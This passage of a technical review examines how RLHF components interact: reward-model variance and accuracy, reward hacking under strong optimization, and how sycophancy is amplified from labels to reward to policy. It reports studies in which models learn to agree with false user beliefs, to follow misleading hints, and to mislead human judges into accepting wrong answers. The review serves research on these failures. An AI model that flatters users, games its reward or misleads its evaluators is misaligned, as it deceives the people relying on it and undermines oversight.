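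### Five reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one starting policy, a fine-tuned version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. They labeled all the preference pairs with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, which served as the true reward. The five reward models differed only in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, that had on-policy pairs. The pairs for the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers.

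The team also built a sixth reward model that was accurate but flat. They divided the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
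| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

These variances are on a common scale because each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. Reward variance is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and the policy can't learn from it because it doesn't choose its prompts. By this measure, about three quarters of the true reward's variance is of no use for training.

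The team then trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO, a method related to PPO that needs less compute, and repeated each run three times. After half a pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

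These correlations cover only six reward models, including the flat one. Among the other five, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation above 0.99, so either property could explain the better results. The flat model separates the two properties, but it is an artificial case. It confirms that flatness can slow training, but it provides little evidence about how often trained reward models are both accurate and flat.

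The true reward is a better test, because nobody altered it to make it flat. It has lower variance than any of the five ordinary models, and over roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, this advantage disappeared. The true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and could eventually fall.

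The result for true reward was also weaker in four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia, where reward variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with true-reward gain, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 with proxy gain. Reward variance thus seems to predict how fast a policy's proxy reward will rise much more reliably than whether its true reward will improve.

### Four reward models for three policies

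Razin and colleagues next trained three starting policies against four public reward models. Two were 1-billion-parameter models, from the Pythia and Llama families, that the team had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. The third was Llama's official instruction-tuned version. The table shows the average gain in true reward over three runs and each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test.

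| | GRM-Llama | GRM-Gemma | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama, official version | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

A different reward model produced the highest true reward for each policy. GRM-Gemma's lead for Pythia was smaller than the variation between runs, but the order of RM-Tulu and GRM-Llama clearly reversed between the two Llama policies. RM-Tulu beat GRM-Llama by 0.042 for the fine-tuned policy, despite scoring 16 points lower on RewardBench, and lost to it by 0.027 for the official one. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but it never produced the highest true reward because it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses.

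The reversal did not appear in the team's other grids. With policies of about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama came first for all three, though its lead was negligible for the official Llama. When the team kept the small policies but replaced RLOO with GRPO, another policy-gradient method, RM-Tulu fell from first to last for the fine-tuned Llama, and all four reward models finished within 0.016 of each other. Either RM-Tulu's original lead depended on the optimizer as well as the policy, or it was partly luck. So changing the policy can change the ranking of reward models, but it does not always do so.

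### Changing the optimizer

A reward model that works well for best-of-n may do badly in reinforcement learning with the same starting policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder accuracy test in *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. To check whether scores on this test predict results in use, they ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly released fine-tuned model. The correlation between test score and average performance was 0.87. They used answers from only this model because stronger models got too many of their 16 answers right to reveal differences between reward models.

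For 17 reward models, the team also ran PPO from the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones from the policy's own family | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the same family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
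| Two trained on a different set of prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark identifies very poor reward models, but above a score of about 50 it no longer predicts the PPO result. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct have the highest test scores and the best best-of-16 results of all 17, yet with PPO they barely improve the policy. One of them beats the weakest of the nine good family members by 56.4 to 48.0 in best-of-16 but loses to it by 54.5 to 60.2 in PPO. The order reverses, though the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable because the two methods were evaluated on partly different benchmarks.

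Some of the 17 runs allow a cleaner comparison. A reward model built on Llama Instruct led to a PPO score of 56.4. Two reward models built on the policy's own starting checkpoint, with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3. Using Llama Instruct as the base model therefore lowered the score by three to four points. Removing the preference data that matched the PPO prompts, with the base model and settings unchanged, lowered the score from 60.4 to 58.5.

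Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. However, they never trained a Llama Instruct policy, so they can't rule out that reward models built on Llama Instruct do badly in PPO with any policy. Razin's results also show that a shared lineage isn't always necessary, since all four public reward models raised the true reward of the Pythia policies and none belongs to the Pythia family.

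### Reusing a reward model on a new policy

A reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for training another, even if the first policy succeeds. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this in simulated environments with a known true reward. They trained a policy and a reward model in alternation, using synthetic preferences on the policy's latest behavior. Then they froze the reward model, discarded the policy, and trained a new one from random parameters.

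In HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run, McKinney and colleagues varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps without changing the number of comparisons. More training gave a better original policy but worse new ones. They hypothesize that a well-trained policy mostly produces good behavior, so the preference data contain few examples of the bad behavior that a new policy starts with, and the reward model can't guide the new policy early in its training. They found no such trend in a small grid environment.

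In another grid environment, the policy earned reward for staying inside a room. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The original policies rarely left the room, so the reward model had little data on the area outside and sometimes assigned it very high scores. Averaging five reward models removed the failures, while the original policies performed about the same either way. Testing only the original policies would therefore not have revealed the failures or the benefit of averaging.

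Researchers have since had more success with reused rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting an existing proxy reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, though, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. Whether a frozen reward model works can therefore depend on how long the new policy trains.

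### Finding where the two models disagree

A full grid measures only the end result for each pair of models. Two groups have tried to find the particular prompts on which a policy and a reward model work badly together. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a grid of ten policies and ten reward models, all trained from Llama 2 7B on different amounts of data. Better policies and better reward models generally gave better results after PPO on Stack Exchange questions, but beyond a certain quality, improving either one further brought no gain.

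To find out why, Lu and colleagues took answers from two of the policies to 1,000 prompts and asked people which was better. The best reward model disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs (the paper's abstract gives 35%). Larger models did not help, with agreement at 60.5% for 7 billion parameters and 60.4% for 70 billion. The reward model had performed well on existing pairs of good and poor answers to the same prompts, so Lu and colleagues infer that it does poorly specifically on what the policy writes. Alternatively, the two policies' answers may be closer in quality than a good and a poor answer, which would make them harder for any judge to compare. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other 27% of the time, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary human disagreement.

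Their measure of the problem, SEAM, gives each prompt a score based on answers that the reward model wrongly prefers to a good reference answer. In its basic form, the score is the sum, over these bad answers, of

policy's probability of the answer × amount by which the reward model overrates it

This is a sensible way to define a joint fault, because an error counts only if the policy is likely to run into it. However, the probability comes from the starting policy, so SEAM would give almost no weight to answers like the emoji ones, which are rare at first and become common during optimization. In practice, Lu and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability per token, which makes the score negative, and they treat the lowest scores as the worst. As written, this formula partly reverses the weighting, because an unlikely answer has a more negative logarithm and lowers the score further.

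Removing the worst 20% of prompts before PPO still improved the results, while removing a random 20% did not. The method worked best with bad answers written by GPT-4, to which the policy gave fairly high probability, and worst with artificially scrambled answers that fooled the reward model but that the policy would hardly ever write. The worst 20% of prompts were also much the same for different pairs of models. Three pairs had 64% to 72% of these prompts in common, compared with 20% expected by chance. Much of what SEAM detects may therefore be difficult prompts, or errors common to all these closely related models, rather than a fault specific to one pairing.

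In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for strong disagreement between the reward model and the policy. For each prompt, they sample several responses from the policy and express both the reward scores and the policy's log-probabilities as standard deviations from their averages. The conflict score of a response is the absolute difference between these two values. For example, a response two standard deviations above the average reward and one below the average log-probability has a conflict score of 3. A second measure compares how the two models rank all the responses to a prompt.

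A conflict between the reward model and the policy can be harmless or even useful, because the reward model may have learned something that the policy hasn't. It can also be a sign of what Liu and colleagues call *shared ignorance*, where neither has learned the relevant information. In one of their examples, neither model was trained on environmental harms, and the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. The scores can't distinguish these cases, so the method sends all strong conflicts to a better judge and uses the judgments to retrain the reward model.

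In a safety experiment, ordinary PPO ended with a harm score of 3.92, where lower is safer. Extra feedback on randomly chosen responses lowered the score to −0.64, and the same amount on high-conflict responses lowered it to −2.90. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the extra feedback itself, and one third from choosing where to apply it. A helpfulness experiment gave a similar split. The method may do less well elsewhere, because the team deliberately trained the policy and the reward model on mostly different types of harm, which created many conflicts.

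The conflict score also misses errors the two models share. If the starting policy tends to flatter and the reward model overrates flattery, they agree, so the method would never send the flattering answers for review. This combination is especially dangerous because the policy writes them often enough for optimization to reinforce them from the first step.

### How much each component contributes

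*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed four components in turn, starting from the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu 2. Better preference data helped most, followed by the choice of algorithm, a better reward model, and extra prompts for PPO. Across 14 preference datasets, the average benchmark score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points on average over five datasets. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters added 0.6 points to the average, though it raised a mathematics score by five points. Prompts closer to the test material helped in mathematics but made little difference overall.

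This ranking and the size of each component's contribution depend on which alternatives the team tried. Some of the 14 datasets made the model worse, while all four reward models were competent and gave PPO averages between 61.6 and 62.8. With one of Malik's deliberately bad reward models, PPO reduced the policy's score by 16 points. If the team had tested a reward model that bad, the reward model might have ranked as the most important component.

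The same study contains a two-by-two table for a safety failure. Ivison and colleagues suggest that volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, tend to prefer more toxic answers.

| Preference data | Algorithm | Safety | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | DPO | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | PPO | 79.4 | 55.9 |
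| UltraFeedback | DPO | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback | PPO | 91.8 | 62.2 |

PPO scores 12.1 points higher than DPO on safety with Chatbot Arena data, but the two algorithms differ by only 0.1 points with UltraFeedback. The interaction between data and algorithm is therefore about 12 points on safety. It is zero on the overall average, where PPO's advantage is 1.2 points with both datasets. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that data and algorithm act independently.

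There is a good case for tracing this failure to one stage, the Chatbot Arena data. With the three other datasets in the comparison, safety stayed at 92 or above under both algorithms. The Chatbot Arena data causes a drop under both, and the algorithm affects only how large it is. Replacing the data would recover all of the lost safety, compared with half from switching to PPO.

### Limits of component swaps

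A swap rarely changes just one property. The public reward models in Razin's grid differ in size, base model and training data, so the grid can show that their ranking changes but not why. Even the five purpose-built reward models, which differed only in the source of their preference pairs, ended up with different variance and different accuracy on both kinds of response. Replacing DPO with PPO also adds a separate reward model and fresh responses from the policy, so any advantage for PPO may have little to do with the algorithm.

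Full grids are rare mainly because they take so much compute. Each PPO run for RewardBench 2 took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Testing all 17 reward models on four starting policies, with three repeats, would take about 157,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times what the whole project used. Lu and colleagues could test a hundred pairings because each run lasted only 200 steps and trained a small set of added parameters. But short runs can miss the late decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues found.

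Many of these experiments also measure only how much the policy improved, and a small improvement can mean slow learning or learning the wrong thing. If the reward is flat, the policy stays close to its starting behavior and longer training would help, but if the reward is wrong, the policy learns unwanted behavior and longer training makes it worse. Recording both the proxy reward and the true reward helps distinguish these cases. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, RM-Gemma raised the proxy reward by 0.47 and the true reward by 0.11, while GRM-Llama raised them by 0.27 and 0.15. RM-Gemma changed the policy more, but much of that change was in the wrong direction. In the worst of the runs with a Llama Instruct reward model, the policy's benchmark average rose only from 54.1 to 54.5. The policy may have learned almost nothing, or it may have learned good and bad habits that canceled out,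 and the average isn't enough to tell which.

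## Following one bias from labels to reward to behaviour

Component swaps measure how changing one part affects the finished model, but not what happens in between. To trace the steps in between, researchers can measure a single bias in the labelers' choices, in the reward model's scores, and in the policy's answers before and after optimization. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. A sycophantic assistant may confirm a wrong calculation, or abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Some researchers also count flattery and uncritical emotional support as sycophancy, but false beliefs are easier to study because someone can check the answer.

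Sycophancy often increases after training on preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that earlier evidence left it unclear whether the learned reward, the optimizer or an interaction between them was responsible. They derived a formula for the size of the increase that shows what each stage contributes.

### How much a behavior changes

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks which other structures are. The starting policy agrees with the claim in 20% of its responses and corrects it in the other 80%. The formula gives the new share of agreeing responses once the policy reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. At that optimum, each response's old probability is multiplied by e^(βr)/Z, where r is its reward score.

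In this formula, β means optimization strength, so a larger β pushes the policy harder towards high reward. It is the reciprocal of the penalty weight that earlier sections called β, so a penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10 here. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's responses to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Let g be any measurable property of a response. Shapira and colleagues proved that

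change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the property tend to have higher values of e^(βr). It is calculated over the starting policy's responses, so nobody has to train a policy to find it. For a yes-or-no behavior such as agreeing with the user, the formula becomes

change in the rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting policy's agreement rate, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Z equals p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

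If every agreeing response scores 1, every correction scores 0 and β = 1, then m₁ is e, or about 2.72, and m₀ is 1. With p = 0.2, Z is 1.34 and agreement rises by 0.16 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 20 percentage points, from 20% to about 40%. The table gives the final rate for other cases.

| Starting rate p | No reward gap | Gap of 1, β = 1 | Gap of 1, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.7% | 16.9% |
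| 20% | 20% | 40.5% | 83.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 96.1% | 99.4% |

The change is zero if any one factor is zero. A policy that never agrees has no agreeing responses to reinforce, and one that always agrees has no corrections to replace. If agreement and correction have the same distribution of scores, m₁ equals m₀. They are also equal when β = 0, because every response then has a weight of 1.

On the log-odds scale, as in the earlier examples, the starting rate no longer interacts with the reward gap or β, but those two still interact with each other.

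### Weak and strong optimization can have opposite effects

For small β, the formula simplifies to

change in the rate ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreement − mean reward of correction)

The difference in brackets is the *mean reward gap*. With a gap of 1, p = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points, and the exact formula gives 1.65.

With stronger optimization, the mean reward gap is no longer enough to predict how behaviour will change, because e^(βr) gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose corrections all score 0, while 95% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 5% score 2, perhaps because they are unusually well written. The mean reward gap is −0.85, so corrections score higher on average. At β = 1, agreement falls from 20% to 15%. At β = 3, it rises to 83%, and nearly all of it comes from the high-scoring kind of agreeing response,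 which made up 1% of the starting policy's responses.

Shapira and colleagues note that rare responses with very high scores can reverse the direction in this way, as the emoji answers did in the earlier example.

They proved a similar result for best-of-n:

change in the average of g = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the responses rank. If every agreeing response outscores every correction by 0.001, best-of-4 raises agreement from 20% to 59%, and best-of-16 raises it to 97%. The same gap would have almost no effect on the optimal policy at β = 1.

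### How labels produce a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues study *mixed pairs*, which contain one agreeing answer and one correction, because only these give direct information about which kind labelers prefer. For each mixed pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a labeler picks the agreeing answer, and average it over the mixed pairs that the starting policy would produce. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labelers' preferences exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the mean reward gap.

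Suppose labelers pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time for every mixed pair. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.2, the log-odds of that preference. With p = 0.2, agreement rises from 20% to 23% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 10, so a bias that an audit of the labels could easily miss can make agreement the policy's usual behavior.

However, labelers can prefer agreement in most mixed pairs without producing a positive mean gap. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude and win only 1% of the time. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.6 for the crude ones. The mean gap is therefore about −0.09, which slightly favors correction, even though agreement wins 54% of all mixed comparisons.

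Under very weak optimization, agreement would fall a little. But at β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 25%, because the policy drops the crude answers and writes more of the plausible ones. The average log-odds in the labels therefore predict the direction of change only while optimization is weak.

Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so Shapira and colleagues require a larger bias to guarantee a positive gap. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model misses them by 2 percentage points on average, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22, which is equivalent to labelers choosing agreement about 55.5% of the time in every mixed pair.

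Labelers may favor agreement because it feels supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the user's misconception and pick the answer that matches their own view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second source of bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when users rate replies in a chat app. If so, having independent labelers judge the same pairs of answers should produce a less sycophantic reward model. Shapira and colleagues didn't run this experiment, which would be a good test of how much the bias depends on how developers collect labels.

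### Testing the sign of the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA. They turned the questions into prompts in which a mistaken user either tentatively suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128.

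The mean reward gap favored agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

Reward models therefore favored correction on most prompts, but optimization does not necessarily reduce sycophancy overall. Suppose agreement scores one point higher than correction on 35% of prompts, where the policy initially agrees 30% of the time, and one point lower on the other 65%, where it initially agrees 2% of the time. At β = 1, agreement across all prompts rises from 11.8% to 19.3%, because the policy already agrees so rarely where the reward favors correction that the decrease there is small.

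The team then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction in which sycophancy changes. They divided the prompts by the sign measured on one model's responses and ran best-of-n with another model, a standard instruction-tuned policy. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. Across the full set of prompts, the policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

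The best-of-n result is partly to be expected, since selecting by a score that favors agreement will tend to select agreement. But the team had measured the score gap on responses written on instruction, and the result could have failed if those differed too much from what the policy writes without such instruction. It could also have failed if the highest-scoring responses tended to disagree, even though agreement scored higher on average. The experiment covers only the step from reward to behavior. It measured no labels, so the step from labels to reward remains theoretical in this work.

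### Does optimization only amplify the bias?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization amplifies the bias but does not create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward. They trace the reward's bias to the preference data, and describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling.

The formula supports them on the direction of the change. Since p(1 − p) and Z are never negative, its sign depends only on m₁ − m₀. In the simple case where all agreeing responses score alike, optimization would reduce sycophancy if labelers favored correction by as much as they now favor agreement. The earlier test of whether labels determine which failure occurs also reversed the bias.

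The size of the failure depends on the reward gap, β and the starting policy. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 3, the policy goes from agreeing 20% of the time to agreeing 83% of the time. Removing the gap would lower the final rate to 20%, and lowering β to 1 would lower it to 40%. Starting from a policy that agrees only 1% of the time, with the same reward and β, would lower it to 17%. The better starting policy therefore reduces the final rate slightly more than the unbiased reward does, but only the unbiased reward eliminates the increase during optimization.

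Even the direction of the change in sycophancy can depend on more than the reward model. In the example with a few well-written agreeing responses, the reward scores were the same at β = 1 and β = 3, but agreement fell at one setting and rose at the other. A starting policy that never wrote in that style would have become less sycophantic at both settings. The reward model was biased in favor of those responses all along, but the bias did no harm until strong optimization was applied to a policy that sometimes wrote them.

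Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the starting policy matters, observing that amplification almost disappears if the policy gives the correct answer high probability whatever the user believes. Biased labels seem to explain why training favors agreement, while the labels, the optimizer and the starting policy together seem to explain how sycophantic the model becomes. If a model was already at 90% before optimization, neither the labels nor the optimizer explains most of its sycophancy.

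### A penalty on agreement

Because biased labels are hard to avoid, Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing response. They derived the smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing:

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

If agreement always scores one point higher than correction, λ is 1 and the penalty cancels the advantage. The policy agrees with the user 20% of the time, as it did at the start. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting policy, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty therefore disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible, but it does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the starting policy.

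The right penalty can depend on the strength of optimization. In the example with well-written agreeing responses, λ is 0 at β = 1 and about 1 at β = 3, so a penalty chosen under weak optimization would fail under strong optimization. A separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation and might not work for new prompts. The team derived a single shared penalty that keeps average sycophancy from rising, though sycophancy could still rise on some prompts.

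Nobody has tested this minimal penalty end to end. Shapira and colleagues report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, but it is unknown whether the minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits. The penalty also needs a detector of agreement, and users often imply their beliefs without stating them. The policy could learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, which would make the detector another proxy reward to exploit. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

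### Earlier measurements at each stage

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already given some attention to the missing link from labels to reward. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they analyzed which features of an answer predict human preferences. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

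Optimizing against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy in these experiments and reduced others. The policy was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The results cover all three stages and fit the formula's dependence on the starting rate. But the experiments didn't trace a single change in the labels through to the finished policy, so we can't tell from them how much of the final sycophancy came from the labels.

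In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied what a reward model learns from preference data by comparing two versions of a small open reward model with 435 million parameters. The earlier version was trained on datasets for tasks such as summarization. The later one was also trained on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were qualities the reward model might learn by accident.

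The team then estimated how many points each feature adds to the reward when the others stay the same, which they call its *feature imprint*. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the preference data moved the reward model in the intended direction but didn't eliminate its accidental preference for eloquence.

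A remaining imprint of 0.81 could still have a large effect once optimization begins. All else equal, it would raise the optimal policy's odds of an eloquent answer by a factor of 2.2 at β = 1 and about 3,300 at β = 10. However, Revel and colleagues measured the imprints on texts in the dataset, and a policy may write eloquent answers of a different kind. They also did not train a policy, so they did not measure the effect on behavior.

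The same study shows why it can be hard to tell whether an error comes from the labels or the reward model. The later reward model agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version, though on about 8% of pairs the earlier version had agreed with the labels and the later one did not. Some of the disagreements may be labelling errors rather than reward-model errors, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with them, compared with 86% of the pairs where both agreed.

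Revel and colleagues suggest that ambiguous pairs in the data are partly responsible. Alternatively, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias that the labelers lack. In either case, no one can tell which of two disagreeing stages is wrong without an independent standard. The team tested the effect of tone more directly by rewriting texts to sound more positive, which often increased the reward model's disagreement with the labels.

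Length is easier to trace than sycophancy because a program can count words exactly at every stage. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied length in three RLHF settings and found that longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains that ordinary RLHF had made over the supervised model. They also tested interventions at several points in the pipeline and concluded that the bias came mainly from reward models, which were easily influenced by length biases in the preference data.

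Their replacement of the reward model is a component swap aimed at one bias, and it provides stronger evidence than a correlation between length and reward. It still leaves two explanations open. Longer answers may really have been better than the supervised model's short ones, or the judges who compared the finished models may also have overrated length. If the judges shared the reward model's bias, a developer could measure an improvement at every stage without the answers becoming more useful.

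### Sycophancy from a correct reward

In the cases described so far, sycophancy increased only where the reward favored agreement with a false belief, but Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, produced a large increase by rewarding only correct answers. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt also contained a hint from a user, such as "Another person suggested D." They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and ran each setting three times.

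After training, the researchers gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much changing the hint changed its answers. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The effect was close to zero for models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. Random guessing among four options is also right 25% of the time.

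Shapira's formula would give the wrong direction for the change in agreement here. On a question with a wrong hint, following the hint earns nothing and the correct answer earns a point, so m₁ is smaller than m₀ and agreement should fall. The formula treats every prompt as a separate optimization problem, but a real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit that earns reward where the hint is right can carry over to questions where the hint is wrong.

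There were no biased labels or reward errors. Following the hints worked better than guessing, so the optimizer increased the reward by exploiting them. A model that was better at arithmetic would presumably benefit less from hints, but the team tested this only with one small model. If ability does matter, the same prompts could be harmless for one starting policy and make another sycophantic.

Soubki and colleagues analyzed the change with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970:

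change in a trait's average = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

Here s is the trait's score for a response, and ω is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The last term covers changes in the score itself. It is zero for sycophancy in a written answer, because the same text is equally sycophantic whichever checkpoint produced it. It may be nonzero for a trait that researchers measure inside the network, since training can change how the model represents the trait.

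If ω is e^(βr)/Z, the covariance term is exactly Shapira's theorem. Soubki and colleagues instead calculated ω from successive checkpoints, so their equation includes any effects that carry over between prompts. At the end of training, the equation's estimates differed from the measured changes in sycophancy by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 would mean following every hint. The equation is true by algebra, so this agreement tests the sampling more than the theory. Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for changes between checkpoints but doesn't forecast later ones.

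They call a trait that spreads without being a target of the reward a *hitchhiker*. In a small simulation, they gave each possible answer a hidden quality that determined its reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A covariance between a trait and reward therefore doesn't show that the trait causes the reward. If sycophancy rises with reward, the reward model may favor agreement, or agreement may simply be common among answers that are good for other reasons. Changing only how much an answer agrees with the user and scoring it again would help distinguish these explanations.

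*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments. Following a hint is a modest example of such a strategy, since it requires no knowledge of the particular question.

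### When the policy changes the labelers' error rate

All these measurements assume that the labelers' bias exists before optimization. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimization can make answers to the same task harder to judge. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each of a model's answers was correct, then compared the verdicts with known answers. One task was answering questions about long passages, and the other was solving programming problems.

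RLHF made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they marked as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

Shapira's formula suggests how this can happen. If the policy never answers a question correctly, optimization has no correct answers to reinforce. If 40% of its wrong answers are convincing enough for a judge to accept, and each accepted answer earns one point, optimization at β = 2 raises that share to 83%. The judges' false-positive rate on this question rises by the same amount, although they would judge any particular answer as before.

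An audit of labels on the starting policy's answers can therefore be accurate and still underestimate the error rate after training. Shapira's measure of label bias has the same limitation because it averages over pairs from the starting policy. The size of the increase must also depend on the conditions under which people judge the answers, since people with more time, or with tools for running the code, would probably accept fewer of the wrong programs.

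This complicates the case for collecting fresh comparisons during training. In Wolf's experiments, new labels on the latest policy's responses reduced overoptimization, but a gold model supplied those labels, so they were correct by definition. Human labelers would have to judge answers that the previous round had made more convincing, and the next reward model would be trained on their mistakes.

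## Comparing checkpoints along the training sequence

Developers who save a checkpoint after every stage can measure a behavior in each one and attribute any change between two consecutive checkpoints to the stage between them. If a model flatters users in 5% of its answers after SFT and in 20% after DPO, the 15-percentage-point increase is attributed to DPO. The method requires no extra training, and outsiders can use it when a project publishes its checkpoints, as the open model families OLMo and Tülu do. The changes attributed to each stage also add up to the total change, while the effects measured by removing one component at a time often don't.

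The differences between successive checkpoints add up to the total change because the method follows a single order. In the earlier invented example, it would attribute 2 points of flattery to biased labels if they came first and 27 if they came second. Shapley values average a stage's contribution over such orders, but a finished pipeline has run its stages in only one.

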